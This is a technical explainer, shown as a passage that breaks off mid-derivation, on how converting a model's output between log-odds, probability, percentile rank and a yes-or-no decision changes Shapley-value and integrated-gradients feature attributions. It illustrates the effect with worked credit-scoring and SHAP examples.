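# How rescaling or ranking a model's output changes feature attributions

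## What an attribution divides, and what rescaling does to it

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a statistical or machine-learning model by dividing the model's output among its inputs, or features. Each feature gets a number, positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it. For a loan applicant with a high estimated risk of default, an attribution might assign most of that risk to missed payments and a smaller part to heavy use of existing credit. Banks can use these numbers when they decline an application on the basis of a score, because they have to explain which parts of the credit record account for the score.

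Applying the same method to the same prediction of the same model can give different attributions depending on whether the output is expressed as log-odds or probability. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared attributions for several outputs of the same simple statistical model with two abstract features. They found that both the sign of a feature's attribution and the top-ranked feature could change with the output. The charts in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also rank the important features differently for log-odds and probability.

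### One model, four outputs

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) describe a common kind of credit model in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. A large collection of small decision trees produces a raw number, the margin, which the lender recalibrates to estimate the log-odds of default. For a probability p, the log-odds are log(p/(1−p)), so zero means an even chance and a negative number means default is less likely than not. The lender declines anyone whose log-odds exceed a cutoff.

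A lender can read that number in at least four ways: as log-odds, a probability, a percentile rank (the share of a reference population that scores below the applicant), or a yes-or-no decision. Each is an output scale, the units in which someone explains the output.

A small invented model makes the differences visible. Let u be the share of an applicant's credit limit in use, from 0 to 1, and let m measure recent missed payments, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst record on file. The log-odds of default are

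f(u, m) = −3 + u + 2m + um

and the lender declines above −1.5. The percentile ranks below are invented too.

| Applicant | Log-odds | Probability | Percentile rank | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0, m = 0 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.40 | no |
| u = 1, m = 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.70 | no |
| u = 0, m = 1 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.88 | yes |
| u = 1, m = 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.99 | yes |

Every column sorts the applicants the same way, apart from the ties in the last one. The log-odds are converted to each of the other columns by an increasing transformation, a function that never reverses the order of two outputs. Converting to probability creates no ties because the transformation is strictly increasing, while converting to a decision creates many. Percentile ranks fall in between, because two applicants tie if nobody in the reference population scores between them.

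The first three columns are therefore interchangeable here for deciding who is riskier. But an attribution divides differences between outputs, and these differences vary from column to column. Going from the third row to the fourth covers half the distance from the top row to the bottom row in log-odds, about two thirds in probability, and less than a fifth in percentile rank.

### Coalition values and the Shapley value

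To measure a feature's contribution, a method must define what the output would have been without that feature. The simplest way is to replace the feature's value with its value in a baseline, which is a single reference input. In this example, the applicant in the bottom row of the table is the one being explained, and the applicant in the top row is the baseline. For any set S of features, the coalition value v(S) is the output when the features in S keep the explained applicant's values and the rest take their baseline values. Two features give four such sets, and the four rows of the table show their coalition values: −3 for neither feature, −2 for utilisation alone, −1 for missed payments alone and 1 for both.

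Often no single baseline stands out, so analysts average over a set of them, called the background data. The choice of background data can change which feature contributes most. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, delinquency contributed most for one declined applicant when the comparison group was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. For the same applicant and model, revolving credit contributed most when the comparison group was passing applicants with a more similar delinquency history.

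Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley attributions, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They used a different, conditional definition of a feature's absence, which averages the output over records that share the known feature values. To make the calculation practical, they then assumed that features are independent, which again results in replacing absent features with values from background data. The two definitions differ when features are correlated. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) fitted a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten features. The conditional definition still gave those seven non-zero attributions, while replacement from a baseline gave them zero.

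Once the coalition values are in place, the Shapley value divides the output. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to split the joint payoff of a game among its players. Features enter one at a time, and each gets the change in the coalition value at the moment it enters. Since that change can depend on which features came earlier, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. For d features,

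φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

Two features can enter in only two orders. If utilisation enters first, it moves the log-odds from −3 to −2, a change of 1. If it enters second, it moves them from −1 to 1, a change of 2. Its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. Missed payments add 2 when they enter first and 3 when they enter second, so their Shapley value is 2.5.

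### Gradients and integrated gradients

A second family of methods starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the gradient as a neural network's natural counterpart to the coefficients of a linear model. In the credit example, the gradient is 1 + m for utilisation and 2 + u for missed payments, or 2 and 3 for the applicant being explained. Each feature is one unit from its baseline value, so multiplying gradient by distance gives contributions of 2 and 3. These add up to 5, but the log-odds rose by only 4.

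The trouble is that a gradient describes the output at one point and nothing about the way there. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker case, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the feature that produced the whole rise gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the explained input x:

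IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explained input. In the credit example, u and m both equal α, so utilisation gets the average of 1 + α, which is 1.5, and missed payments get the average of 2 + α, which is 2.5.

These match the Shapley values because the formula is simple, but the two methods can disagree. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley values assign half to each number. Integrated gradients also need a model whose gradient exists along the path, so they can't be used on the decision trees in many credit models.

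Both methods satisfy completeness: the attributions add up to the explained output minus the reference output. In the example, the attributions 1.5 and 2.5 add up to 4, the difference between the output of 1 and the reference output of −3. Sundararajan and colleagues value this property most when someone uses the score as a number, as in setting insurance premiums, and not only to pick the top label. Completeness also means that switching from log-odds to probability must change at least the sizes of the attributions, because their total has to change from 4 to 0.684.

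Features can also interact, meaning that one feature's effect depends on another's value. Full utilisation adds 1 to the log-odds of an applicant with a clean payment record and 2 to those of an applicant with the worst record. The extra unit comes from the term um and belongs to neither feature alone, and both methods split it equally between the two. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use an example with only an interaction, the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. Changing either feature alone leaves the product at zero, and each gets one half. Models without interactions need no such split. For example, Lundberg and Lee note that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average.

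### Straight-line changes, and what the axioms cover

Some changes of scale leave the relative sizes of the attributions unchanged. Suppose the lender reports risk in points, as 600 + 50 × log-odds. The four coalition values become 450, 500, 550 and 650. Utilisation adds 50 or 100 points, depending on the order, so its attribution is the average, 75. Missed payments add 100 or 150, for an attribution of 125. Both attributions are 50 times what they were in log-odds.

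Multiplying a model's output by a positive constant a and adding a constant b multiplies each feature's Shapley value by a. Every coalition value v(S) becomes a·v(S) + b. A feature's contribution is a difference between two coalition values, so b cancels and a factors out. Averaging contributions over orders or background data preserves this scaling. Integrated gradients scale the same way, since adding b leaves the slope unchanged and multiplying by a multiplies the slope everywhere by a. Doignon, Moretti and Öztürk, in *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games*, use the same argument for a wide class of rules that rank the players of a game, including the Shapley value.

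So a change of output scale can alter the order of features only if the transformation is curved, meaning that its graph is not a single straight line. The conversion to probability, the conversion to percentile rank and the jump at a cutoff are all curved in this sense. Recomputing the example with probabilities gives 0.267 for utilisation and 0.417 for missed payments. The original values of 1.5 and 2.5 have not shrunk by the same factor, so utilisation's share of the total has risen from 37.5% to 39%. With the yes-or-no decision as the output, its share is zero, because at this cutoff missed payments alone determine the decision, whichever feature enters first. Missed payments have the larger attribution in all three cases, but with more features the order can reverse.

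Researchers usually defend these methods by listing axioms, properties that a fair division should have. Sarpong and Commey give four for the Shapley value: completeness, symmetry (interchangeable features get equal credit), dummy (a feature that changes nothing gets zero) and linearity (the attributions of a weighted sum of outputs are the weighted sum of their attributions). For a given set of coalition values, only one division satisfies all four. Changing the output scale changes the coalition values, and the axioms then determine the division of the new values.

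None of the four axioms preserves the order of features in general. With a single baseline, a feature that the model ignores still gets zero after any transformation, and two interchangeable features still tie, but symmetry and dummy don't determine the order of other features. Linearity covers affine transformations but not curved ones. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that, under linearity, doubling a model's output doubles the attributions.

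Other common axioms do not provide the missing guarantee. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for two models that compute the same function, but log-odds and probability are different functions of the applicant's record. Lundberg and Lee's consistency property compares one feature's attribution across two models, not the attributions of two features within one model. Affine scale invariance concerns the units of the inputs, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit for temperature, not the scale of the output.

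Proportionality comes closest. This axiom requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give 5 and 1. Cubing the sum is a strictly increasing transformation, and Sundararajan and Najmi calculate that integrated gradients then give 180 and 36, still five to one, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46, less than four to one. Integrated gradients satisfy the axiom and the Shapley value does not, but the axiom's condition is narrow, and the credit formula above does not meet it because of its um term.

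### Which order, and which kind of instability

"The order of features" can mean signed order, which sorts attributions from most positive to most negative, or absolute order, which sorts them from largest to smallest, ignoring sign. Attributions of +1.5, +0.4 and −2.0 are in signed order, but in absolute order −2.0 comes first.

Most importance charts use absolute order. By default, the bar chart in the SHAP Python package sorts features by absolute value. The package's *beeswarm plot* and the *sv_importance* chart in the R package shapviz use the mean absolute value across many cases. A letter explaining a refusal calls for signed order, because the applicant needs to know what raised the estimated risk.

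Changing the output's scale can change the order of features by absolute attribution without changing their order by signed attribution, or the other way round. If one feature's attribution goes from +1.5 to +0.10 and another's goes from −1.2 to −0.15, the signed order stays the same but the absolute order reverses. The opposite can happen when a lender converts log-odds of default into a score where higher numbers mean lower risk. If the conversion multiplies the output by a negative constant, every attribution changes sign, so the signed order reverses while the absolute order stays the same.

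Attributions also vary for reasons unrelated to the output scale. Exact Shapley values for d features require 2ᵈ coalition values, so software often samples feature orders at random, and the estimates vary from run to run. Sarpong and Commey note that the variance of such an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of sampled orders. Retraining can also change attributions because it produces a different model. Switching attribution methods can change them a great deal. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

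Rescaling the output leaves the model, the applicant, the baseline and the method unchanged. In the two-feature example the attributions are calculated exactly, so more sampling would not bring the log-odds split of 1.5 to 2.5 any closer to the probability split of 0.267 to 0.417.

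## Why Shapley values change when the output is rescaled

In the two-feature credit example, missed payments had the larger attribution on every output scale. The documentation of the SHAP package contains an equally small model in which the order reverses. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* draws four random features, A to D, and defines log-odds that depend on only two of them:

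f = 1(A > 0) + 100 · 1(B > 1.5)

The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The page's text gives B's cutoff as 2, but the code uses 1.5. The explained case has A = 0 and B = 0, so it meets neither condition and its log-odds are 0. The background data are 500 random rows from a standard normal distribution. About half have A above 0, and only a few have B above 1.5.

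| Output scale | Attribution to A | Attribution to B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −0.506 | −6.0 |
| Probability | −0.113 | −0.027 |

C and D get zero on both scales because the model does not use them. The other attributions are negative because the explained case scores lower than the average background row. In log-odds, B's attribution is about twelve times the size of A's, but in probability it is only about a quarter the size.

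The code doesn't set a random seed, so the figures change slightly with each run. Replacing the 500 rows with the exact normal distribution gives −0.5 and −6.7 in log-odds and −0.112 and −0.030 in probability, so the reversal isn't due to the particular sample.

SHAP explains the reversal in terms of evidence, which adds up in log-odds but not in probability. Going from a probability of 98% to 99.99% adds 5.3 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4, even though the second change is five times as large in probability. A feature that mostly turns near-certainty into greater certainty can therefore rank high in log-odds and low in probability. B is such a feature, since meeting its condition raises the log-odds from 0 or 1 to at least 100.

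That explains the direction of the change. The exact numbers follow from the linearity of the Shapley value.

### Splitting a score into yes-or-no questions

The printed attributions imply that A was above 0 in 253 of the 500 background rows (50.6%), B was above 1.5 in 30 rows (6%), and both conditions held in 15 rows (3%).

The model has only four possible outputs: 0, 1, 100 and 101. Each output equals 0, plus 1 if it is above 0, plus 99 if it is above 1, plus 1 if it is above 100. The probability can be split at the same three thresholds. It equals 0.5, the probability at log-odds of 0, plus 0.231 if the output is above 0, plus 0.269 if it is above 1, plus practically nothing if it is above 100, because at log-odds of 100 the probability is already within 10⁻⁴³ of 1.

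This works for any increasing transformation g. If t₀ < t₁ < … < tₖ are the outputs that the model can produce, then

g(f) = g(t₀) + Σⱼ [ g(tⱼ) − g(tⱼ₋₁) ] × 1(f > tⱼ₋₁)

where j runs from 1 to k. The term g(t₀) is a constant, so no feature gets credit for it. The rest is a weighted sum of yes-or-no outputs, so by linearity their Shapley values add up with the same weights:

φᵢ[ g(f) ] = Σⱼ [ g(tⱼ) − g(tⱼ₋₁) ] × φᵢ[ 1(f > tⱼ₋₁) ]

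The last factor is a threshold attribution, the Shapley value of an output that is 1 if the score is above c and 0 otherwise. Here c is tⱼ₋₁, but any c from tⱼ₋₁ up to but not including tⱼ gives the same result. The factor in front is how much g rises from one possible output to the next. The threshold attributions depend on the model, the explained case and the background data, but not on g, so changing the output scale changes only their weights. If the outputs vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral over c, and the weight at each c is the slope of g there.

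Doignon and colleagues prove the same result for games in general. They write any game as a weighted sum of yes-or-no games, where the weights are the steps between successive coalition values. They show that the credit any linear rule assigns in the original game is the same weighted sum of the credits it assigns in the yes-or-no games. Their result applies directly when there is a single baseline, because each coalition value is then one model output. With background data, each coalition value is an average of many outputs, so the split has to come before the averaging. Linearity allows this as long as the averaging uses the same weights on every output scale.

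In the SHAP example, take a threshold c between 0 and 1. A row is above it if A is above 0 or B is above 1.5, which is true of 53.6% of the background rows. Setting A to its explained value of 0 lowers this share to 6%, setting B to 0 lowers it to 50.6%, and setting both to 0 lowers it to zero. So A takes away 0.476 if it enters first and 0.506 if it enters second, for an average of −0.491. B takes away 0.03 or 0.06, for an average of −0.045. The other two ranges of c work the same way:

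| Range of c | What puts a row above c | A | B | Weight in log-odds | Weight in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A above 0 or B above 1.5 | −0.491 | −0.045 | 1 | 0.231 |
| 1 to 100 | B above 1.5 | 0 | −0.060 | 99 | 0.269 |
| 100 to 101 | A above 0 and B above 1.5 | −0.015 | −0.015 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying each threshold attribution by its weight and adding the products for each feature reproduces the printed results. In log-odds, A gets −0.491 − 0.015 = −0.506, and B gets −0.045 − 5.94 − 0.015 = −6.0. In probability, A gets 0.231 × (−0.491) = −0.113, and B gets 0.231 × (−0.045) + 0.269 × (−0.060) = −0.027.

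The log-odds scale puts 98% of its weight on thresholds between 1 and 100, where A makes no difference. The probability scale puts 54% of its weight there and the other 46% on thresholds between 0 and 1, where A's attribution is eleven times B's.

The same table can be used for other output scales. A yes-or-no decision puts all the weight on the range that contains the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, for example, the attributions of A and B would be −0.491 and −0.045, and with a cutoff of 50 they would be 0 and −0.060. A percentile rank weights each range by the share of the reference population in it. The order of A and B can change between scales only because the order of their threshold attributions differs between ranges.

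### A logistic regression is enough

A reversal can also happen in a logistic regression, where the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features with no interactions. It doesn't require a large set of background data or a jump like the extreme one of 100 in the SHAP example.

A logistic regression model is linear on the log-odds scale, so the coefficient-times-distance rule for linear models applies there, as SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* notes for a model that classifies film reviews. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves a broader result for generalized additive models, which add up a separate, possibly curved, function of each feature. Shapley values recover those functions if absent features take background values, or under the conditional definition of absence if the features are independent.

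Suppose a logistic regression has three features and a single baseline with log-odds of 0. Compared with the baseline, the explained case's value of feature 1 raises the log-odds by 2.1, and its values of features 2 and 3 lower them by 2 each. The log-odds attributions are therefore 2.1, −2 and −2. The coalition values are:

| Features at their explained values | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
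| none | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.891 |
| 2 alone, or 3 alone | −2 | 0.119 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| 2 and 3 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −1.9 | 0.130 |

Feature 1 enters first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third. It raises the probability by 0.391 when it enters first, 0.406 when it enters second and 0.112 when it enters last, so its attribution is the average, 0.303. Feature 2 lowers the probability by 0.381 when it enters first and 0.395 when it enters last. When it enters second, it lowers the probability by 0.366 if feature 1 entered first and by 0.101 if feature 3 did. Its average over all the orders is −0.336, and feature 3 has the same attribution by symmetry.

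Rescaling the output from log-odds to probability changes the attributions from (2.1, −2, −2) to (0.303, −0.336, −0.336). The first feature's attribution goes from the largest in absolute value to the smallest. The signed order stays the same, as it must in a model without interactions and with a single baseline.

Shapley values change because equal steps in log-odds produce unequal steps in probability. The curve that maps log-odds to probability is steepest at a probability of 0.5 and flattens towards 0 and 1. In a third of the orders, feature 1 enters after features 2 and 3 have pushed the probability down to 0.018, where the curve is so flat that adding 2.1 to the log-odds raises the probability by only 0.112. Feature 2 loses most of its effect this way in only one of the six orders, when it enters after feature 3 and before feature 1.

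For thresholds between −1.9 and 0, the threshold attribution is −2/3 for each of features 2 and 3 and 1/3 for feature 1. Everywhere else between −4 and 2.1, feature 1's threshold attribution is twice the size of theirs. The range from −1.9 to 0 gets 31% of the weight in log-odds but 42% in probability, which is enough to reverse the order of the features in this example.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the same flattening in models that are usually very confident, with top probabilities often above 0.95. Suppose two redundant cues support a prediction. Removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Near even odds, the same drop in log-odds could lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.30. Attributing changes in probability therefore makes both cues look weak, even though each contributes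 substantial evidence.

Moving the baseline changes the logistic regression's probability attributions even if the log-odds attributions stay the same. If the baseline has log-odds of 3 instead of 0, and the three effects are still 2.1, −2 and −2, the probability attributions are 0.250, −0.226 and −0.226. Feature 1 again has the largest attribution. The log-odds attributions alone therefore don't determine which feature has the largest probability attribution.

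*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which introduced a fast way to compute exact Shapley values for decision trees, says there is no simple way to adjust finished attributions exactly for a non-linear transformation of the output. For transformed outputs, it uses an approximation that handles each background row separately and averages the results. The running time therefore grows with the number of background rows, and the experiments used 200.

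### Interactions that appear with the curve

Feature 1 of the logistic regression always adds 2.1 to the log-odds, but it adds 0.391, 0.406 or 0.112 to the probability, depending on the other features. Converting log-odds to probability therefore creates interactions, which the Shapley value divides among the features. Sundararajan and Najmi describe attributions as a kind of forced linearization of a function, and the logistic regression's output is linear in log-odds but nonlinear in probability.

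*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023), which studies a variant of the Shapley value, treats the non-additivity of probabilities as a built-in limitation of explaining classifiers with additive methods, and suggests explaining log-odds where possible. But log-odds are additive only if the model has no interactions on that scale, and the credit example has one, the term um. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* checked how well a sum of separate feature effects fitted a model's outputs on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The median R², the share of variation that the fit accounts for, was 0.333 in log-odds and 0.028 in probability. Because the two figures concern different targets, we can't use them to judge which scale is better, but neither is close to 1, which an additive model would reach.

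When the log-odds already contain interactions, a single baseline is enough to reverse the signed order as well. Doignon and colleagues give a pattern of coalition values for three players, a, b and c, in which this can happen. Player a contributes nothing without b or c, and b and c are substitutes for each other. To turn this into a credit model, let b and c be two warning signs that usually reflect the same problem, and let a be something that makes the problem worse. The baseline applicant has none of the three, and the explained applicant has all of them. The log-odds below are invented:

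| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none, or a alone | 0 | 0.500 |
| b, c, or both, without a | 2 | 0.881 |
| a with b, c, or both | 5 | 0.993 |

In log-odds, feature *a* has an attribution of 2 and the warning signs have 1.5 each. In probability, *a* has 0.075 and the warning signs have 0.209 each. All the attributions are positive, so the ranking reverses whether it uses signed or absolute values.

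Only two ranges of thresholds matter here. For thresholds between 0 and 2, either warning sign is enough, so b and c get one half each and a gets nothing. For thresholds between 2 and 5, a is necessary and gets two thirds, while b and c get one sixth each. The two ranges have weights of 2 and 3 in log-odds, but 0.381 and 0.113 in probability. Feature a mostly raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.99, which is a large step in log-odds but a small one in probability.

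### Averaging before or after the conversion

Unequal steps explain the reversals with three features and one baseline. They can't be the whole explanation of the SHAP example, where only two features have any effect. With two features, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their coalition values when each is alone:

φ₁ − φ₂ = v({1}) − v({2})

With a single baseline, each of these coalition values is one model output. An increasing transformation can't reverse the order of two outputs, so it can't reverse the signed order of the two features either. Doignon and colleagues prove this for a wide class of rules that includes the Shapley value.

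In the SHAP example, each coalition value is an average over 500 rows. When A alone takes its explained value, 6% of the rows still have an output of 100 and the rest have an output of 0, so the average log-odds are 6.0. When B alone takes its explained value, the average is 0.506. Converting these two averages to probabilities would give 0.998 and 0.624, preserving their order. But for a probability output, the software converts each row before averaging, which reverses the order, giving 0.530 with A alone and 0.617 with B alone.

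The difference comes from the 30 rows where B is above 1.5. A row with an output of 100 has a huge effect on an average of log-odds, but in an average of probabilities it counts as 1, only twice as much as a row at even odds.

If the software had converted after averaging, it would have attributed −0.062 to A and −0.436 to B, and B would have stayed in first place. So the reversal in SHAP's own example depends on the averaging as well as the shape of the curve.

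Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, provide a way to look inside the average. They prove that an attribution over background data equals the average of the attributions computed against each background row separately. This follows from linearity and holds when absent features take their values from the background rows. In the SHAP example there are only four kinds of row:

| Background row | Number of rows | A, log-odds | B, log-odds | A, probability | B, probability |
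|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition holds | 232 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A above 0 | 238 | −1 | 0 | −0.231 | 0 |
| Only B above 1.5 | 15 | 0 | −100 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Both conditions hold | 15 | −1 | −100 | −0.116 | −0.384 |

A and B keep the same order in every row. Wherever B has an effect, its attribution is larger than A's on both scales. But rescaling changes how much each kind of row contributes to the average. In log-odds, a row where B matters contributes a hundred times as much as one where A matters, which easily makes up for B mattering in so few rows. In probability, it contributes only about twice as much, so the 238 rows where only A matters outweigh the 30 where B does.

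Merrick and Taly found a similar pattern in a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They explained a low prediction for a person who, like more than 90% of people in the dataset, had a capital gain of zero. Against the whole dataset, the average attribution was −0.03 for capital gain and −0.10 for marital status. But against one cluster, which contained 4.4% of the background rows and had an average prediction of 0.99, the attribution for capital gain was −0.70. These rows would probably affect the average attribution more in log-odds, where an output close to 1 can be very far from the rest.

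Positive and negative effects can also cancel out in an average. In Merrick and Taly's model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a tiny average attribution for one prediction, even though it had the largest attribution against more than 60% of the background rows. Its effect was positive against some hours and negative against others. A curved transformation of the output changes such effects by different amounts, so an average attribution that is close to zero because they cancel can easily change sign.

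### What a feature at its average contributes

Kumar and Chandran calculate the effect of averaging exactly for a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. Because the features are independent, both definitions of absence give the same coalition values. They rescale the features so that both have an average of 0 and a coefficient of 1. The log-odds are then β₀ + x₁ + x₂, where β₀ is the log-odds of the average case. The features differ only in their standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, and σ₁ is larger. A bank approves a case if its log-odds are at least 0.

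Suppose that some of the features are known. The log-odds then have an expected value μ and a remaining variance s², which comes from the features that are still unknown. The coalition value on each scale is:

| Output scale | Coalition value |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | μ |
| Probability | Φ( μ / √(λ + s²) ) |
| Decision | Φ( μ / s ) |

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The constant λ is 8/π, about 2.55, and comes from approximating the logistic curve with a normal one. For a probit model, which already uses the normal curve, λ is 1 and the formula is exact. Once both features are known, s is zero and the decision is 1 or 0.

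The Shapley values follow from averaging over the two possible orders. In log-odds, feature 1 gets x₁, whatever the other feature's value and however much either feature varies. In probability it gets

φ₁ = ½ [ Φ( (β₀ + x₁) / √(λ + σ₂²) ) − Φ( β₀ / √(λ + σ₁² + σ₂²) ) ] + ½ [ Φ( (β₀ + x₁ + x₂) / √λ ) − Φ( (β₀ + x₂) / √(λ + σ₁²) ) ]

Feature 2's formula is the same with the subscripts swapped. For the decision, λ is 0 and the actual decision replaces the term that contains both features' values.

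These formulas can give nonzero Shapley values even when every feature is at its average. For example, suppose β₀ = 1, the standard deviations are 2 and 1, and x₁ = x₂ = 0. The Shapley values of the two features are then both exactly zero in log-odds, but 0.071 and 0.021 in probability, and 0.239 and 0.089 for the decision.

Kumar and Chandran explain that learning a feature's value can change the expected log-odds and also reduces the uncertainty about them. Shapley values in log-odds depend only on the change in the expected value, which is zero for a feature at its average. Shapley values in probability also depend on the uncertainty. With β₀ above zero, most cases lie on the upper part of the curve, where a rise in log-odds changes the probability less than an equal fall does, so uncertainty lowers the average probability. In the example, the average probability over all cases is 0.642,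 while the average case has a probability of about 0.735. Learning that a feature is exactly average removes some of the uncertainty, which raises the expected probability and gives the feature a positive Shapley value.

A feature slightly below its average can then have a negative attribution in log-odds and a positive one in probability. This could not happen in a logistic regression with a single baseline, because adding a given feature to any coalition would move the output in the same direction, and increasing transformations preserve that direction.

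The uncertainty also affects which feature ranks first. If β₀ is 0 and both features have the same positive value, their log-odds attributions are equal, but the feature that varies more gets a larger attribution in probability and in the decision. Kumar and Chandran illustrate this with a bank that approves a case when its probability is above one half. Suppose both features equal 0.1 and feature 2 hardly ever moves the log-odds by more than 0.1. Someone who knows only feature 1 can be almost sure the bank will approve the case, but someone who knows only feature 2 has learned very little, because feature 1 could still outweigh it.

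Suppose features 1 and 2 have standard deviations of 2 and 1, β₀ = 0, and both feature values are positive. Feature 1 then has the larger attribution for the probability unless x₂ is more than 1.36 times x₁, and for the decision unless x₂ is more than twice x₁. For instance, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.2, feature 2 has the larger attribution for the log-odds (1.2 versus 1), but feature 1 has the larger attribution for the probability (0.219 versus 0.197).

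When a case crosses the cutoff, the decision jumps from 0 to 1, and each feature's attribution jumps by one half. Two cases with nearly identical features on either side of the cutoff can therefore have very different attributions for the decision, even though their attributions for the log-odds or probability would be almost the same.

### How often the scales disagree

Kumar and Chandran also simulated a million cases for each of several settings. They counted how often the output scales disagreed about the sign of an attribution and about which feature had the largest one by absolute value. These are their results for expected log-odds of 0:

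| Standard deviations | Sign: log-odds vs probability | Sign: log-odds vs decision | Top feature: log-odds vs probability | Top feature: log-odds vs decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 21.63% | 0.00% | 6.95% |
| 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 21.63% | 3.53% | 6.95% |
| 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 21.63% | 6.95% | 6.95% |

When the features vary very little, all cases fall on a short, almost straight piece of the curve, so the attributions for log-odds and probability agree. If the features vary widely, nearly every case has a probability close to 0 or 1, so the probability is almost the same as a yes-or-no decision. The attributions for probability and for the decision then differ in sign in only 0.30% of cases, and the top feature differs in 0.00%.

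The middle row is the most realistic of the three, since log-odds in the hundreds are rare outside invented examples. Moving the expected log-odds from 0 to 1 in that setting increases the disagreement between log-odds and probability to 10.71% for the sign and 5.53% for the top feature. Lenders often predict outcomes that are much more lopsided than that. However, these percentages are not estimates for real credit models, because they come from two independent normal features, one of which always varies twice as much as the other.

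To measure importance over a whole dataset, Kumar and Chandran added up each feature's absolute attributions across all cases. With standard deviations of 2 and 1 and expected log-odds of 0, feature 1 was 2.00 times as important as feature 2 in log-odds, 2.19 times in probability and 2.28 times for the decision. With standard deviations of 5 and 1, the ratios were 5.00, 6.41 and 6.26. The more variable feature's relative importance was therefore greater in probability and for the decision than in log-odds. But feature 1 came first in every setting they reported, so a chart of overall importance would have ranked the two features the same way on all three scales, even where the top feature differed between scales in several percent of individual cases.

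## When the order of features cannot change

Some features keep their order on every output scale, however nonlinear the conversion between scales is. Doignon and colleagues studied when this happens in games generally. They asked when the order of the coalitions by performance is enough to determine the ranking of the players, because people can often agree on which of two coalitions performs better but not on how much better.

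Two games are ordinally equivalent if they put the coalitions in the same order, with the same ties. A game is stable for the Shapley value if the Shapley value ranks the players the same way in every ordinally equivalent game. The order of two players can be stable even when the rest of the ranking isn't.

With a single baseline, every coalition value is a model output. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the output therefore produces an ordinally equivalent game, and every ordinally equivalent game can be produced this way. So two features form a stable pair exactly when no such transformation can change their signed order.

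### A complete reversal with three features

Stability can fail for every pair at once. Take a small decision tree with three yes-or-no features, a, b and c, and write its outputs on two scales:

| Features at their explained values | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 3 |
| c | 3 | 5 |
| b and c | 4 | 6 |
| a and c | 6 | 7 |
| a and b | 8 | 8 |
| a, b and c | 9 | 9 |

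Both columns rise from top to bottom, so the two games are ordinally equivalent. On the first scale, feature a adds 1 if it enters first, 6 if it enters after b alone, 3 after c alone and 5 if it enters last. The first and last cases each have probability one third, and the other two each have probability one sixth, so a's Shapley value is 3.5. On the second scale, a's contributions in these four cases are 1, 5, 2 and 3, so its Shapley value is 2.5.

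The attributions for a, b and c are 3.5, 3 and 2.5 on the first scale and 2.5, 3 and 3.5 on the second, so changing the scale reverses the ranking.

Doignon and colleagues use these numbers to make the same point about the Banzhaf index, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every coalition equal weight. With three players, the difference between any two players' scores is the same under both rules, so if the order of two players reverses under one rule, it also reverses under the other.

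### Comparing two features in every company

To see why the ranking reversed, it helps to compare two features directly. Let S be a company, meaning any set of the other features that contains neither i nor j. Subtracting one Shapley value from the other and collecting terms gives

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ]

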